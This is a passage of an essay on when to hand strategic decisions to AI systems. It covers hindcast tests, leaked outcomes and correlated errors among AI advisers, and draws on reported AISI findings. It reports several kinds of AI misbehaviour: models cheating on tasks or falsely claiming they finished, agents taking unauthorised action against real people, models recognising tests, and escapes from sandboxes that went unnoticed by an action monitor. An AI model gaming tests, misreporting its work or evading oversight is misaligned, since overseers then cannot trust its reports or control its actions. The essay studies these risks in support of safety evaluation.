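Greenblatt would like a full graph of this kind that includes the length and difficulty of the tasks, but he expects real results to be messier and the final judgment to be a best guess. A flat column could also come from an AI that works out the best test people could run and behaves just well enough to pass it, which would make it look like method A. To catch such an AI, Greenblatt suggests examining its internal reasoning or misleading it about the tests, if necessary by building a fake world around it.

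### A hindcast of the missile gap

A hindcast seems a natural way to test a strategist. An AI that doesn't know how a past decision turned out gives advice on it as if it were living back then. Greenblatt points out that researchers could use AIs to find out what a particular way of reasoning would have predicted from particular information, even if nobody reasoned that way at the time.

The missile gap would make a good case, because American agencies disagreed in 1960 and later intelligence showed that even the lower estimates were too high. A test could go as follows:

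1. Developers train a model only on text written before 1961.
2. Evaluators give it the estimates of the air force, army and navy, along with the evidence behind them, and tell it that the date is December 1960.
3. The AI states the probability that the Soviets will have more than 50 long-range missiles on launchers in mid-1961. It also advises the incoming president on whether to speed up American missile production, and says what evidence would change its advice.
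4. Evaluators score the forecast against what the United States later learned, and historians mark the reasoning.

An AI that said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09, and one that accepted the air force's estimate and said 90% would get 0.81 (lower is better). The historians would check whether the AI pointed out that each service's estimate supported its own budget, and whether it asked for more satellite photographs. Evaluators could then repeat the test with only the air force's figures, to see whether the AI points out that information is missing.

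A leak would spoil the test. Historians have written for decades that there was no missile gap, so a single later memoir in the training data, or an archivist's note on a scanned document, could give away the answer. Suppose evaluators think the AI is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge, and that a good judge would get this case right 70% of the time and a poor one 30%. Without a leak, a right answer makes it 70% likely that the AI is a good judge. If there is a 50% chance that the answer leaked, and any AI that knows the answer will give it, the odds are

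(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.65,

which is a probability of only 57%. If the answer certainly leaked, getting it right is no evidence of good judgment.

Evaluators can look for leaks by asking about later events that nobody could have foreseen, such as the results of sports matches in 1962. If the AI names too many winners, its training has included later information. But there may not be enough text from before 1961 to train a capable model, and if developers use a modern model to help train it, the modern model may pass on later information about the missile gap.

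The choice of case can also reveal the answer. Evaluators are likely to pick famous mistakes, so an AI that suspected it was being tested could guess that the official estimate was wrong without knowing anything about missiles. Evaluators could discourage such guessing by including cases where officials underestimated a threat, as American agencies did with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

Even a hindcast with no leaks tests only the forecast, not the advice about missile production. Greenblatt concedes that good strategic decisions seem harder to test with historical examples. If that were the only remaining obstacle, he would want people to make those decisions for a while, which would slow things somewhat, while the AIs looked for a way around it.

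### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to doubt that human judges would notice the most important errors in safety research done by AIs, even if those AIs are not scheming. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published it in May 2026. The research they discuss includes estimating whether the next model is scheming, which a laboratory would need to do before handing over.

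Their main worry is that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose a model's first hundred memos contain 90 errors that reviewers can spot and 10 that they can't. If training on the reviewers' ratings removes 95% of the errors they can spot and none of the others, the next hundred memos will contain four or five visible errors and 10 invisible ones. The reviewers will see a large improvement, even though most of the remaining errors are ones they can't spot.

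AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers with a lot of AI work to check will miss more, and some arguments may be too complex for any human to follow.

Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but less so as the work becomes harder to check.

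Human experts also make lasting mistakes. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea that physicists abandoned after experiments and the theory of relativity. That mistake did little harm, but if experts wrongly judge a powerful AI to be safe, a company might deploy it before anybody finds the mistake.

Greenblatt shares some of these concerns, and varying the supervision is partly meant to detect such problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar experiment that uses tasks an expert can check but a non-expert can't. Non-experts would supervise the AI, and experts would then count the remaining errors. The experiment works only while some people know more about the task than the AI does.

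### Ten advisers who share one flaw

Asking several AIs may not catch an error if they all make it. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, anyone who treats them as independent will greatly underestimate the danger. AI-written research is especially prone to shared errors because the AIs may share training data, methods and even an underlying model.

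In an invented example, a laboratory asks ten AI advisers whether its next model is safe enough to take over the research. The laboratory initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. Each adviser is right 80% of the time, and all ten say yes. If their errors are independent, the odds that the model is safe enough are (0.8 / 0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the advisers share a flaw that makes them all say yes whatever the truth is. The probability that all ten say yes is

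0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.197 if the model is safe, and

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.100 if it isn't.

The odds are now about 2 to 1, a probability of 66%. If the laboratory had asked just one adviser and heard yes, the odds would have been 0.82 / 0.28, a probability of about 75%, so the other nine answers weakened the case. Ten independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time. Complete agreement therefore raises the probability that the advisers share the flaw, from 10% to 67%.

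Advisers that share a flaw would rarely agree on everything, so a laboratory shouldn't be greatly reassured if one adviser disagrees with the others. It could measure how much its advisers' errors overlap by giving them questions with known answers. Two advisers that are each wrong on 20% of the questions should both be wrong on about 4% if their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 15%, the second adviser adds little as a check on the first.

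That measurement might not hold for a new kind of model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the overlap can change suddenly. For example, if a model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would be wrong at the same time. Greenblatt suggests combining several different approaches to reasoning when nobody knows which is best, but this helps only if the approaches make different mistakes.

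### Models that may recognise a test

Recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption behind Greenblatt's tests. In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had done this. When investigators asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. But in replays of the scenario, it attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, uninvolved person.

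Asking an AI what it thinks is right may be a poor way to predict what it will do. An official might ask whether an adviser should ever leave out evidence the client would dislike, and get an excellent answer. To find out whether the AI leaves such evidence out, the official would have to plant some in the files the AI is given and read the memo it writes.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that they behave better or that they are better at recognising tests. Evaluators could compare runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In another set of evaluations, two Claude models never tried to sabotage safety research on their own initiative, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently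 because they knew they were being evaluated.

It is also becoming harder to see how models reach their answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind the post, that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

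A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from two tests. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems, without writing down any working, that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. In the second, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. AISI was testing a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

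In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They used imperfect measures of how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write.

An official who asks an AI about a pause would want to read its reasoning to see whether it considered the right things. But if the AI can weigh the question without writing, the reasons in its memo may not be the ones that decided its answer. Evaluators running a hindcast have the same problem. Remembering how the missile gap ended takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so leaked knowledge of the outcome could decide the AI's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

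The tests are still worth running because an AI that fails them has a fault developers can study. But until developers can show that an AI isn't adjusting its behaviour to the test, a pass should count for much less than a failure.

### How much to hand over

The most cautious arrangement is to treat the AI as one adviser among several and let people decide. Greenblatt considers this for the highest-level strategic decisions, but he isn't sure it would lower the requirements for the AI by much. People who can't check the advice may simply follow it. An official can reduce this danger by choosing human advisers who don't all consult the same model, and by asking them to write down their views before they read the AI's memo.

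People could also defer to AIs on particular tasks and keep strategy for themselves. Greenblatt thinks that if an AI were trustworthy at everything except strategic choices, people might make those choices until a later AI could. This arrangement fits the current evidence best, since AIs have good records on forecasts and none on decisions such as whether to pause. But it would be slow. If the AIs work at 50 times human speed, a week of deliberation by a board would delay them by the equivalent of nearly a year of their work.

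Greenblatt thinks full deference to AIs is likely to be the best option only if a developer is in a great hurry and can't get more time. He says a rushed handover would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be far better. In the most desperate case, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming.

Whether to defer therefore depends on the alternatives. Suppose a laboratory thinks that continuing under human direction has a 50% chance of ending well, and its tests suggest that deferring to the AI has a 60% chance. It should defer, unless a treaty could give it two more years and raise the chance under human direction to 75%. But if it defers and the tests missed the kind of errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so that the true chance is 40%, it has given up control for worse odds because of a mistake it couldn't see.

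A company may not want good advice either. Greenblatt points out that an AI with sound judgment might tell its developer that the company has been reckless. The company would then have a reason to train the AI not to say so, or might refuse to slow down when the AI recommended doing so.

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly over a broader version of this question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither man named Anthropic. The company said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

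Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that giving it more freedom is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

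Amodei's distinction doesn't settle who should decide on a pause, because choosing when to train the next model is a task within one company but could affect everyone. Amodei did say that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. Letting AI develop such systems by itself is a large part of what full deference would involve.

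Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. That is reasonable for cars because companies can count crashes over millions of miles, but nobody will have comparable statistics for AI systems that decide whether to pause. Performance is also only part of the disagreement. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and no test of an AI's judgment can show whether that preference is right.

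### People as the standard of comparison

Greenblatt suggests aiming for an AI whose judgment matches that of top human experts in safety research. He thinks judgment comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, although these four disagree a great deal. He expects new evidence to settle many such disagreements. In his view, poorer judgment within this range might make the work several times less efficient but would probably not ruin it.

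That seems too optimistic about strategy. Someone who thinks racing has an 80% chance of ending in disaster will choose differently from someone who thinks the chance is 5%, and if the second person is wrong, the result could be much worse than a delay. None of these experts has had feedback on a decisive outcome, so nobody knows how good a standard they set.

Greenblatt replies that the same problem would arise if human researchers did the work. He is right to compare AI with people when the question is who should decide, because someone has to. But the comparison is a poor way to judge whether the risk is acceptable, because an AI could match the best human strategists and still have a high chance of causing a catastrophe. It might then be better to delay the decision for as long as possible.

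A fair comparison of human and AI strategists also has to account for how far a mistake spreads. A human strategist who is wrong usually has colleagues who disagree, while an AI may be running as 100,000 copies with the same fault. People also have much less experience with AI mistakes than with human ones.

An important advantage of AIs is that researchers can test them in ways they can't test people. Nobody can make a human strategist forget how the missile gap ended, though evaluators could disguise a less famous case, as Green and Armstrong did with their eight conflicts. Developers could train an AI without knowledge of how 200 past decisions turned out, then test it on them. If they could keep the outcomes from leaking and stop the AI from recognising the tests, they might have better evidence about its judgment than anyone has had about a human strategist's.

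Even if the AI then seemed just as good as the people it would replace, there would be a reason to leave strategy with the people for now, because a full handover may be irreversible. This reason is weaker if waiting is also dangerous, for instance because a rival is about to hand over strategy to an AI it has hardly tested.
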